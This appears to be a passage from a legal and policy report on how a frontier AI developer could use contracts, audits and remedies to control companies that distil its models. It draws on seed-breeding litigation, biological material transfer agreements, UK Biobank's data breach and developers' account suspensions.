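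The court supervised three sets of comparisons, run by independent experts while both sides watched. In the first, government geneticist Charles Stuber separated the plants' enzymes with an electric current, which reveals what version of a gene each plant has. A plant inherits these versions from its parents. LH38 had a version that its other claimed parent lacked, so on Holden's account it should have come from L120. But Oh43 lacked it too. The results were consistent with descent from Pioneer's line, and Stuber called Holden's account "possible but ... highly unlikely".

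The second method, liquid chromatography, separates a seed's proteins and shows them as a series of peaks. LH39 had two peaks that Oh43 did not. The result again counted against L120 and was consistent with H3H.

Holden asked for the third comparison. Over three seasons, the experts grew the disputed lines and compared traits such as ear shape and silk colour. They also crossed the lines and checked the offspring's vigour, since crosses between close relatives grow weakly. LH39 looked much like H3H, but Holden's experts measured other traits and found substantial differences. The judge called the results "sweet and sour pork", apparently meaning that they were mixed.

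The tests could rule parents out but could not prove parentage. The court's own scientific adviser also doubted the assumption that L120 was the same as Oh43. Holden argued that Pioneer had shown only that derivation was possible, and cited an earlier case in which the same court had rejected expert evidence that put the probability of causation anywhere between 20 and 80%. The appeal judges disagreed because Pioneer's experts had said that derivation was more likely than not, and because the tests taken together supported that conclusion. The enzyme and protein tests examined different genes, so together they were more accurate than either alone.

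Pioneer also had no direct evidence of how Holden got H3H, and the court called that question close. Holden's founder had admitted searching "friendly farms" for stray Pioneer plants and obtaining several lines that way. The judges held that Holden's poorly explained gap in its records and the disposal of the L120 seed supported an inference that it had taken Pioneer's corn improperly. They relied on the general principle that a court may infer that evidence was unfavourable if the party controlling it fails to produce it.

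Pioneer's expert estimated Pioneer's lost profits at $140,109,691, assuming that it would have won its usual 36% share of the sales that went to hybrids made from Holden's lines. The trial judge thought a third of that was realistic and awarded $46,703,230. The order also barred Holden from distributing 177 inbred lines that contained the disputed corn or its descendants until the court decided what should happen to them. The appeal court upheld the award but, over one judge's dissent, refused Pioneer a further $29 million in interest. The trial took 37 days, and the litigation lasted more than a decade.

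### A developer with no training records

Suppose A's watermark test flags S1, and B replies that it trained S1 on its own data but has since deleted the data and the logs. A court could use much of the method from Pioneer's case. It could make B commit to an account of S1's training before B sees A's test results, and appoint its own expert to hold T's secret key and supervise the tests. If B names a starting model and a dataset, the expert can train a small model the same way and check whether the test flags it too, much as the geneticists used Oh43 as a stand-in for L120.

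The inference from missing records would be harder to draw, because training logs are electronic, whereas seed is a physical object. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set a stricter test for electronic information, under which a federal court may presume that lost information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. Routine deletion long before any dispute would rarely meet that test. A could still point out that B has nothing to support its own account, which also counted heavily against Holden.

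Holden's missing records looked suspicious partly because breeders normally kept them. AI developers keep such records less consistently, and many public datasets do not identify the model that generated them. A small company might honestly not know whose text it used. That explanation would be less believable from a large laboratory that tracks every training run.

The judges also reasoned that H3H was so unusual that anyone who duplicated it had probably done so improperly, and Holden never claimed to have acquired it lawfully. T's answers, by contrast, are widely available online. B could admit that S1 learned from them but say they came from a public dataset, and no test of S1 would contradict that claim.

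A can avoid most of this argument by having B promise in their contract to keep a list of its training data and a copy of S1 from before distillation. If B doesn't have them, it has breached the contract, and A doesn't have to persuade a court to infer anything from their absence.

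## Audit rights and remedies for breach

A contract can require a company that distills a frontier model to keep a list of its training data, but the frontier developer also needs the right to read the list. Software companies use audit clauses to check whether customers run more copies than they paid for, and patent owners use them to check whether licensees have underreported sales. Some of Monsanto's growers agreed to inspections of their fields and storage bins.

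### From trigger to finding

Audit clauses commonly let the owner inspect once a year without giving a reason. A distillation contract should also allow an extra audit for cause, such as a positive watermark test on an undeclared model or a complaint from a hospital that uses S1. B will want notice so it can prepare its accounts, but thirty days' notice would also give it time to delete a training log. The contract should therefore require B to keep specified records for several years, whether or not an audit is coming.

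The contract needs to define the scope of the audit carefully. The University of California (2023) puts the audit right in the "Books and Records" section of most of its licences. If A did the same, B could hand over its invoices but refuse to let anyone test S1 or talk to B's engineers.

A will want its own staff to inspect, because they know T best. B will object that A's staff would learn how B trains its models. An independent expert can solve this by signing a confidentiality agreement and telling A only whether B kept its promises and the evidence needed to support each finding.

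According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2013), a consultancy, most royalty licences make the licensee pay for an audit if it finds a shortfall of more than roughly 2 to 5% of what the licensee reported. A safety audit produces no such percentage, so the contract could instead list failures that would make B pay, such as a missed test or a student model that B never reported.

After a royalty audit, the licensee pays what it owes. The contract between A and B has to specify a different remedy, such as requiring B to stop distributing S1 until it has passed the missed test. It should also name a neutral expert to settle factual disputes, since a lawsuit could take years.

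### What royalty and software audits recover

Over 14 years, the University of California's audits found about $6.6 million in unpaid royalties at a net cost of $591,000, or about $11 for every dollar spent. A desk audit, which relies mainly on documents the university already has, costs about $3,000. Consultants told the university that about half of desk audits lead to a full audit, which costs $40,000 to $60,000 on average. Checking a licence therefore costs about $28,000 on average (3,000 + ½ × 50,000).

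Even at that rate of return, most campuses had no systematic monitoring because they lacked the staff. The office that ran the audits also bore their cost and got nothing back when it found unpaid royalties. Such limited monitoring may be common. The advisory firm Stout notes that licences almost always include an audit right but that some licensors tend not to use it.

*Getting your fair share* (Kaufman, Elliott and Stewart, 2011) reports that the audit firm Invotex found underreported royalties in 88% of the licences it audited. Invotex sells audits, and licensors choose which companies to audit, so the figure for all licences is probably lower. Its breakdown of the causes is more useful to A. Questionable readings of the licence accounted for 41% of the underreporting, and unreported sublicences for 6%. B could similarly exploit a vague definition of a distilled model, or fail to report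 C.

Software audits are frequent and expensive for customers. Flexera, which sells tools for managing software licences, found in its 2026 survey that 48% of organisations had faced an audit in the past year and 44% had spent more than $1 million on audits over three years. The spending figure covers customers' costs and does not measure how much vendors recovered. Only 31% of organisations had visibility into the AI software they used, so many could struggle to tell an auditor whether they were running S1.

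Safety audits recover no unpaid royalties to offset their cost, so auditing 20 distillers a year at $50,000 each would cost A $1 million unless the contract shifted some of the cost to the distillers. Under the university's proposal for its largest licences, a licensee with annual sales above a threshold, such as $5 million, would hire and pay an independent auditor, and the university would review the results and decide whether to investigate further. A could reduce its costs by requiring the same from any distiller whose student model has many users.

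### What an auditor of a distilled model needs

| Evidence | What it would settle | Why B would resist |
|---|---|---|
| A list of training data and the source of each part | Whether S1 learned from T, from another student of T or from a public dataset | The mixture of data is one of B's most valuable secrets |
| Prompts that B sent to T, and T's answers | Which skills B copied and which accounts it used | The prompts may contain customers' information |
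| Training logs and saved copies of the model, including one from before distillation | Whether B's account of the training is true | They reveal B's methods and computing costs |
| Records of who has S1 and how they use it | Whether anyone put S1 to a forbidden use | B owes its customers confidentiality, and it has no usage records for copies on their machines |
| Safety test results, including failures | Whether B tested S1 before release, and what it knew | An injured person could use them in a lawsuit against B |

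Testing the finished S1 cannot replace this evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on final models could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Tests on the model alone can also miss what users can do with it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that good surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

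The auditor should also be able to interview B's engineers. The consulting firm CRA describes an audit for a college research foundation that had licensed a protein-growing technology to a large biotechnology company, which denied using it for certain products. CRA sent consultants trained in microbiology to talk to the company's technical staff, and learned that the company had made numerous products with the licensed process and left them out of its royalty calculations. An accountant reading the sales ledger would probably have missed this, because the ledger would not show how the company grew each protein. B's sales records would not show how it trained S1 either.

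### Audit rights along the chain

B grants A an audit right by signing the contract. C can grant an audit right to B, in which case A can use it only through B. C can also grant the right directly to A if the contract between B and C names A as a beneficiary. B may be as reluctant to audit a paying customer as to sue one. The University of California treats sublicensing as a risk because a licensee is likely to accept its sublicensee's figures without reviewing them critically.

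An audit of B would at least show A which companies received S1 from B, but not which companies received S2 from C. If B had published S1 for anyone to download, A might learn little more than the number of downloads. Hobbyists are unlikely to accept inspections in return for a free file, and A could not inspect thousands of them anyway. A could reasonably limit the audit right to companies that distil S1 further or offer it to more than a set number of users.

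D never agreed to be audited, so A has no right to inspect it. A would need a lawsuit to compel D to hand over documents. If A were suing B in an American court, it could subpoena D for documents relevant to that case, though the court could limit what D had to hand over.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders inspect

Anthropic and OpenAI would usually be in A's position, but in late 2026 both agreed to let outside researchers examine their own development work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six-person team can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to EconoTimes, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories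 and decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. B would have a stronger argument for redaction on those grounds, because the party demanding the audit is also an AI developer.

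OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's description, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This covers much of what an auditor would need from B.

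The individual agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

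Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce can publish a list of its requests, including those OpenAI refused.

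Some safety researchers were disappointed because Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

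These agreements all cover the developer's own models, and none gives anyone a right to inspect a model that a customer distilled. Both companies also agreed voluntarily, after public pressure that a small distiller would never face. A could still borrow the preset redaction categories, the right to disclose what an auditor could not see, and the route for appealing a refusal. It should not copy the rule that lets the inspected company decide what counts as secret, because B could use that rule to hide the breach. A neutral expert should decide instead.

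### Damages and agreed sums

The ordinary remedy for a broken contract is damages, a payment meant to put A where it would have been if B had kept its promise. If B underpaid a royalty, A's loss is the shortfall. Pioneer could estimate the profits it lost to Holden's corn from its usual share of the market. But if B promised to test S1 and did not, A may have lost no sales. If a patient is injured by following dangerous advice from S1, A cannot collect damages for the patient's injury.

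A might ask for the cost of the test that B skipped. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962), a mining company broke its promise to restore a family's farmland after digging for coal. The work would have cost about $29,000 but raised the farm's value by only $300, so the Oklahoma Supreme Court awarded $300. Other American courts have awarded the full cost of the promised work in similar disputes. If a court followed *Peevyhouse*, A would receive almost nothing for a skipped $200,000 test.

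A can more easily recover its actual expenses, such as the cost of investigating the breach and warning users. It can also ask B for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse A if someone injured by S1 successfully sues A. Courts do not normally award punitive damages for breach of contract.

The parties can avoid having to prove loss by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach. American courts enforce the agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and they are more willing to enforce it when the loss is hard to prove. They do not enforce a penalty, which is a sum meant to punish or deter.

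That rule causes trouble for safety terms. Suppose testing S1 costs $200,000, A audits one distiller in five each year, and an audit detects a missed test 90% of the time. A then has an 18% chance of catching B if it skips the test. If B cares only about money, it will run the test only if the agreed sum is more than $200,000 / 0.18, or about $1.1 million. A would have to defend that figure as an estimate of its own loss, perhaps by counting the cost of retesting S1 and every model made from it.

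English law is more accommodating. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), a motorist was charged £85 for staying almost an hour too long in a free car park. The operator had lost no money, but the UK Supreme Court enforced the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the amount was not out of proportion to that interest. A could argue that preventing misuse of T's abilities is also a legitimate interest, which is a reason to choose English law for the contract.

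### Injunctions and termination

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. An American court will generally grant one only if money would be an inadequate remedy, so A's difficulty in proving its loss helps A get one. The judge also weighs the hardship to B and the public interest. A dangerous flaw in S1 would favour A, though hospitals' dependence on S1 might make the judge hesitate. The contract can state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, but judges do not have to accept that.

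An order against B also covers its employees and anyone who knowingly helps B disobey, but it does not cover C merely because C has a copy of S1. Still, an early order like the one against Holden could prevent most of the spread if B is the only source. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that AI developers had enforced their model terms only by suspending accounts, and that none had sought damages or an injunction.

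A can suspend B's account, a form of termination, without going to a judge. A can cut off B's access to T within minutes and, if S1 runs on A's platform, switch off S1 as well. This gives A considerable leverage over a distiller that wants updates from T or plans to train another student.

Termination does much less if B holds S1's weights. B might argue that ending the contract ended its own promises, including the ban on weapons work. The contract should therefore state that the use restrictions, record-keeping duties and audit rights survive termination.

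### Ordering the deletion of a model

Google's Gemma terms require a licensee to delete derivatives when Google ends the agreement, so a contract can require the deletion of a distilled model. A can require a senior officer to certify the deletion and an auditor to check B's servers and backups, but B could still keep a hidden copy on a single drive. B also cannot delete the copies it has given to C.

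The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the agency required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete any face recognition models or algorithms the company had developed with users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

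Both orders covered models that a company had developed using the data, whether or not the models contained any of it. A similar definition would easily cover S1. But A cannot obtain such an order itself, and the FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, not private breaches of contract. The FTC would have a more plausible case if B had told customers that S1 had passed safety tests that B never ran.

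### Public weights and foreign companies

| Remedy | If S1's weights are public | If B is in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | A can still sue B, but the copies stay in use | A may need a local court to collect the money |
| Agreed sum | A can set one for unauthorised release | It works best if B has paid a deposit |
| Injunction | It can stop B from distributing more copies | A foreign court may refuse to enforce it |
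| Termination | It has no effect on downloaded copies | A can still cut off access to T |
| Deletion | B deletes its own copy only | A depends on B's cooperation or a local authority |

Suppose 10,000 people downloaded S1 before A discovered a flaw, and 99% of them obeyed a request to delete it. The remaining 100 copies would be enough for anyone who wanted to misuse the model, and anyone who kept a copy could upload it again. A copyright owner can ask a website to take down infringing copies, but A probably has no copyright in S1, so it would have to rely on the site's own rules. A withdrawal notice still helps with a flaw that careful users want to avoid, such as bad medical advice, but it does little against people who want the dangerous ability.

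Remedies are also harder to enforce when B is in another country. No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, and they have enforced some and refused others. Arbitration is more dependable, because the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries, including China, to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. An award of money is easier to enforce than an order to delete a model, because enforcing deletion would require a local court to supervise B's computers.

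A can reduce its dependence on foreign courts by obtaining security before the distillation starts. B could pay a deposit, or its bank could issue a letter of credit that pays A when a neutral expert confirms a breach. This does not help against a company that harvests T's answers through false accounts, because that company will have given no security and A may not know which country it is in.

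## How often material transfer agreements have been enforced

A right to sue or inspect has little effect if nobody uses it. Biologists have exchanged materials under written agreements for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how often providers act when recipients break the terms.

### Twenty-four lawsuits

Bubela and colleagues searched for variations of "material transfer agreement" in Westlaw's databases of American and British cases and in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, and found 23 cases. They found one more in Lex Machina, a database of intellectual property suits. They count 24 sets of litigation in total, but their breakdown covers only the first 23.

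| What the case was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Breach of the agreement, including its confidentiality terms | 4 |
| A related claim, such as unjust enrichment | 1 |
| Another dispute in which the agreement served as evidence | 18 |

Most of the cases concerned biomedicine, and only six came from other fields, such as biofuels and agriculture. Six of all the cases involved only companies. In the rest, a research institution was usually in a dispute with a company, another institution or one of its own employees.

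In the 18 indirect cases, the agreement helped a court answer some other question. A company's agreement with a laboratory could show that the company did business in a state and could be sued there. An agreement could also show whether two groups had collaborated, which affects who counts as an inventor, or whether one of them had promised to hand over its patents. A contract between A and B might help A in the same way. If it named T as the teacher of S1, A could use it as evidence in a trade-secret case without suing for breach.

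An unjust enrichment claim asks a court to make someone give up a benefit gained unfairly at another's expense, even if they broke no promise. In *Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary v. QLT*, one of the disputes Bubela and colleagues cite, a jury awarded the hospital 3.01% of the sales of an eye drug on this basis, and an appeal court upheld the award in 2009.

Very few material transfer agreements lead to lawsuits. In a survey of 414 biomedical researchers published in 2005, scientists made an average of about nine requests for materials over two years, and 42% of requests required an agreement. That is nearly two agreements per scientist per year, or about 190,000 per decade for 10,000 scientists. Even if all four breach cases had come from those scientists in one decade, there would have been only about one case for every 47,000 agreements.

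### Deterrence or neglect

Bubela and colleagues consider two explanations for the low number. Recipients may comply because the agreements are well drafted and monitored. Or institutions may lack the staff to monitor and enforce the agreements, and most of the materials may not be worth a lawsuit. They think the second explanation is more likely.

Their reasons come mainly from how universities handle the agreements. The office that negotiates them has to earn money from the university's research and also help scientists share it. It spends its time on complicated agreements for materials of little commercial value, and it often lacks the expertise to monitor them. Suing is expensive and can damage research relationships, and some of the cases were bitter. MIT's head of technology licensing told the National Research Council in the 1990s that her office would accept a professor's signature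 with "no strings" when both universities used the standard agreement.

Terms are harder to enforce when they are passed along to later recipients. In an international project to breed mice with disabled genes, the original agreement for distributing the European mice claimed rights over later research, which looked like a serious problem for the international partners. An institution that receives material on such terms has to enforce them for somebody else and gains nothing from it, much like a gene bank under the plant treaty.

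Deterrence would explain the low number only if breaches were rare, and the limited evidence suggests they are not. In a survey described in Drexel University's *NIH Policies Influence Scientists’ Data-Sharing Behavior, According to Drexel-Led Study*, almost a quarter of the scientists admitted that they sometimes or always neglected to file material transfer agreements. They also reported few penalties for ignoring policies on sharing. Neglecting to file an agreement is not the same as breaching one, but it leaves the recipient without contractual obligations.

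The databases would miss some disputes, such as those that ended with an angry letter, a private settlement or an arbitration award. They would have missed St. Jude's dispute with Penn if Penn had paid before anyone sued. The true number of disputes is therefore higher than 24, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to change the conclusion that enforcement is rare. Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues (2018), in *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials*, also concluded that very few agreements are ever likely to be enforced, and that their main use is to record where material came from.

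### Saying no

Providers can also protect themselves by refusing to send the material, which costs less than enforcing an agreement. In the 2005 survey, 19% of the scientists said their most recent request had been denied. Among genomics researchers the rate was 18%, up from about 10% in the late 1990s. Suppliers reported refusing about half as often as requesters reported being refused, so the true rate is probably between the two.

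Each year, about one scientist in six had a project delayed by more than a month because another academic was slow to send material, and about one in 14 abandoned a project because another academic refused to send it. Negotiating the agreement stopped work for more than a month in 8% of requests. Of the agreements scientists signed, 29% contained some form of reach-through claim and 26% restricted publication.

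The survey also shows that providers were protecting competitive and commercial interests, since laboratories with more competitors and scientists with business interests refused requests more often. The ability to refuse access to T gives a frontier developer stronger control than a right to sue, but the developer may likewise use it more against rivals than against dangerous users.

Terms that scientists did not see had little effect on them. Only 5% regularly checked for patents on the knowledge they used. Of the 32 who knew they were using patented knowledge, none gave up a line of research because of the patent. An engineer at C who downloads S1 may give its licence just as little attention.

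### Bacteria for an art project

Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, wanted bacteria for a project with an art collective. Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, ordered them from the American Type Culture Collection, a repository that supplies microbes to approved institutions. Its agreement prohibited passing them to third parties, but Ferrell gave them to Kurtz. Federal prosecutors charged both men with fraud in 2004. In *Buffalo case highlights MTAs*, lawyers and university officials said the indictments showed how an agreement that many researchers regarded as red tape could be used against them in court.

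In 2008 a federal judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz, after Ferrell had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. According to Bubela and colleagues, evidence of misrepresentation was lacking, and the indictment did not allege that either man "even knew about the transfer restriction".

The case was a fraud prosecution, which requires proof of intent, so it does not show how a contract suit would have ended. A university can be bound by an agreement its scientists have never read. But the people who handled the bacteria may not have known the rule, and a rule cannot stop people from passing material on if only the legal department knows it. A should make B promise to tell the engineers who work with S1 about the restrictions, and should keep evidence that B did so.

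### Material that had already spread

The vaccine company Bavarian Nordic and the virologist Anton Mayr sued a competitor, Acambis, over a weakened virus used in a smallpox vaccine. A federal court in Delaware decided the case in 2007. Bubela and colleagues cite it as support for their warning that once a material has spread widely among researchers without an agreement, it is usually too late for its originator to claim rights in it.

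D's dataset is in a similar position. If thousands of people already have T's answers without any terms, A gains nothing by attaching terms to the next copy. A has to set any conditions it wants on a kind of material before the first transfer.

### The virus from Paris

In 1983 the Institut Pasteur in Paris sent the US National Cancer Institute samples of a virus later named HIV. An American researcher signed a promise to use them only for research, and not commercially without Pasteur's consent. The US government then patented a blood test for the virus and licensed it to manufacturers. Pasteur sued in December 1985, claiming the Americans had used its samples to develop the test.

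The Claims Court, which hears contract claims against the US government, dismissed the suit because Pasteur had skipped a procedure required in disputes over government purchasing. In *Institut Pasteur v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal because the agreement was not a purchase. Later that month, the American and French governments announced a settlement in which the two sides shared the credit and the royalties. No court decided whether the Americans had broken the promise.

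Evidence about the virus's origin kept improving after the settlement. HIV varies a great deal from patient to patient, but the virus in the American test was almost identical to Pasteur's. In 1991 Robert Gallo, who led the American laboratory, accepted that the French virus had probably contaminated its cultures, and in 1994 NIH agreed to give Pasteur a larger share of the royalties. A contract for distilled models could similarly let A reopen a settlement if a better provenance test becomes available.

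Pasteur had two advantages over A. It knew exactly who had received the samples, and the test was valuable enough for two governments to negotiate over it.

### UK Biobank's terms for trained models

Data is more like a model than a mouse is, because anyone with a copy can make another for free. UK Biobank gives researchers around the world access to health data on about 500,000 British volunteers. A researcher's institution must first sign a standard, non-negotiable agreement, which UK Biobank also calls a material transfer agreement. It limits them to an approved project and forbids them to pass the data on.

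UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* explains how the agreement applies to a model trained on the data. The researcher owns the model, including the weights, but must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other researchers. The researcher may also give the trained model to outsiders on any reasonable terms, but first has to work out whether the model could do any of three things:

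- retrieve any participant's actual data;
- generate equivalent data about individuals, real or synthetic;
- otherwise give its user something comparable to working with the data itself.

If so, the researcher may not release it. Researchers also may not feed individual-level data into a publicly available generative model.

Unlike the definitions of a derivative in AI licences, this rule depends on what somebody could get out of the model, not on whether the model contains the data or was made to resemble anything. UK Biobank wants to protect its volunteers' privacy, so a model that cannot reveal anything about individuals can go to anyone without further conditions.

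A could not release students of T on the same basis. If a hospital's model cannot reveal patients' records, a second model trained on its answers is unlikely to reveal them either, so UK Biobank has little need for a flow-down clause. But the abilities that worry A do pass from teacher to student through answers. A could adapt the rule by letting B release S1 only if S1 had no listed dangerous ability, and by requiring B to repeat the check on any student it made from S1. Someone else could still add such an ability later with further training.

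The duty to return the weights would be more useful to A. If B had to deposit a copy of S1 with a neutral expert, the expert could run provenance tests that need the weights, and B could not later claim to have lost the model.

The weak point of UK Biobank's rule is that the researcher decides whether the model is safe to release. In June 2026 a committee set up by UK Biobank to review its security warned of "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data, and asked for a faster review of the problem (UK Biobank (2026)). UK LLC (2025), which provides secure access to data from other long-running British health studies, avoids this judgement by not currently letting researchers take models out of its secure environment, though they may ask to bring models in.

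### Data for sale

The committee was investigating a serious breach. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings and found three that seemed to offer data on individual participants, with names and other direct identifiers removed. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Its *A message to our participants* called the incident "a clear breach of the contract" by the academic institutions.

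Its analysts could trace the data because the participants' ID numbers differ from project to project. A screenshot in one listing was enough to identify the hospital whose project it came from. The numbers served as a fingerprint identifying the customer, which Anthropic's watermark does not do. A could get some of the same benefit by planting a different fingerprint in each authorised distiller's version of T.

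The tracing did not settle who was responsible. Two hospitals blamed a postgraduate student and a temporary employee, who were not registered on the project and had used a colleague's account. In the remaining case, the screenshot matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital got from the seller came from a different project in Shanghai, and nobody has explained the mismatch. The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them.

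UK Biobank banned the hospitals identified in the three listings from further access and told one hospital to close its projects and confirm that it had deleted all the data. The committee's report mentions no claim for damages. Alibaba, which had signed no agreement with UK Biobank, removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved. The UK's data protection regulator began asking whether a third party had committed a crime. A seller who signed no agreement can still break data protection law, but no comparable law protects T's answers.

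At the government's request, UK Biobank shut its research platform and emailed 28,582 researchers to say that they had lost access, including those who had done nothing wrong. It had planned to reopen in early May, but in November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) still described a reopening in stages, with stricter vetting, monitoring and penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a meeting on 16 December and offers its researchers an update on the process.

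### Seven hundred missing confirmations

The committee was also worried about already downloaded data. Until 2024, researchers could download data to their own computers but had to delete it when their projects ended. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted it.

The agreement gives UK Biobank the right to audit deletion, and the committee recommended using it on the riskiest cases. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that institutions would get no further access until they proved they had deleted the data, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). This gives institutions a strong reason to comply only if they want more data. Lord Tarassenko, who had led a project using the data, also pointed out that the institution that signed the agreement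 may never learn that a researcher posted data on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before moving to another university.

UK Biobank now searches for such leaks itself. Under its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, automated tools check GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day, and an AI system assesses whether a suspicious file contains real participant data. If a researcher does not remove the data, UK Biobank can send a takedown notice under US copyright law, which A could hardly do for S1. It also threatens permanent bans and legal proceedings.

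These searches cannot find data sold privately or kept on a hard drive. An independent expert who advised the committee said UK Biobank might never have learned of the Xianyu listings without the tip-off, because none of its existing checks had detected them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the incident that oversight has to continue after a researcher gets access and that someone must be accountable for what happens to the data. UK Biobank is now adding a check on every file that leaves its platform. It estimates checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate most of the work in 2027.

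### What the enforced agreements had in common

The disputes that led to large payments or shared royalties involved valuable products: an eye drug, a test for HIV and the cancer treatment developed at Penn. A provider that cares only about money will sue if its chance of winning, p, times the sum it would win, L, is greater than the cost of the case, c:

pL > c

If a case costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of success, suing makes financial sense only if a win would bring in more than $2.5 million. Few mouse strains are worth that much. The damages for a skipped safety test may be close to zero, in which case A would lose money by suing unless the contract set an agreed sum for the breach.

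Providers also acted against recipients they could identify. Pasteur had one laboratory's signature, and UK Biobank had a list of institutions. UK Biobank could impose each ban itself, without going to court, because the hospitals wanted something it could withhold.

The evidence that clear definitions lead to enforcement is weaker. St. Jude obtained a settlement although the judge found its definition ambiguous, and Pasteur obtained one before anyone had established where the virus in the American test came from. A valuable product can make up for unclear wording because the other side will pay to end the uncertainty. Clear wording may also lead recipients to comply without a dispute, and a count of lawsuits would miss those agreements. Little money is at stake in a safety term, so A needs clear wording more than St. Jude did.

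| Condition | B, which signed with A | C, which got S1 from B | D, which used a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim worth suing over? | For lost revenue, perhaps; for a skipped test, only with an agreed sum | Rarely, unless C is a large company | A has no contract claim |
| Are there few recipients? | Yes | Only if B limits who gets S1 | No |
| Does A know who they are? | Yes | Only if B reports them | Usually not |
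| Can A withhold something they want? | Yes, access to T | Perhaps, if C is also A's customer | Only if D is also A's customer |

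## How model licences have fared in practice

Biologists rarely sued over transfer agreements, and UK Biobank's strongest sanction was to withhold further data. AI developers have enforced their terms in much the same way. In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that developers had gone no further than suspending accounts. That still appears to be true in early December 2026, as there is no confirmed report of a suit for damages or an injunction, or of a settlement.

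Developers have nonetheless described licence terms to governments as a safeguard. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about the risks of open models in fields such as health care and criminal justice, and Meta replied that Llama 2's acceptable use policy prohibits specific high-risk uses. The agency's report then listed government approval of model licences as one policy option.

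### Suspended accounts

The best-known account suspensions involved rival developers. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, and OpenAI suspended its account. ByteDance said it had removed the GPT-generated text from its training data earlier that year. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. That was years before American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. If the report is right, OpenAI's terms may have influenced a large company without a lawsuit.

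In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to Wired. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had violated its ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was normal in the industry. Anthropic let it keep access for benchmarking and safety tests.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen customer keys to make harmful images on its hosted version of OpenAI's models. A judge let it seize a website the group relied on. But Microsoft based its main claims on statutes covering computer fraud, digital locks and racketeering. A company that distils through its own paid account has stolen no keys, so a developer would have a much weaker case against it under those statutes.

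### Accusations against Chinese companies

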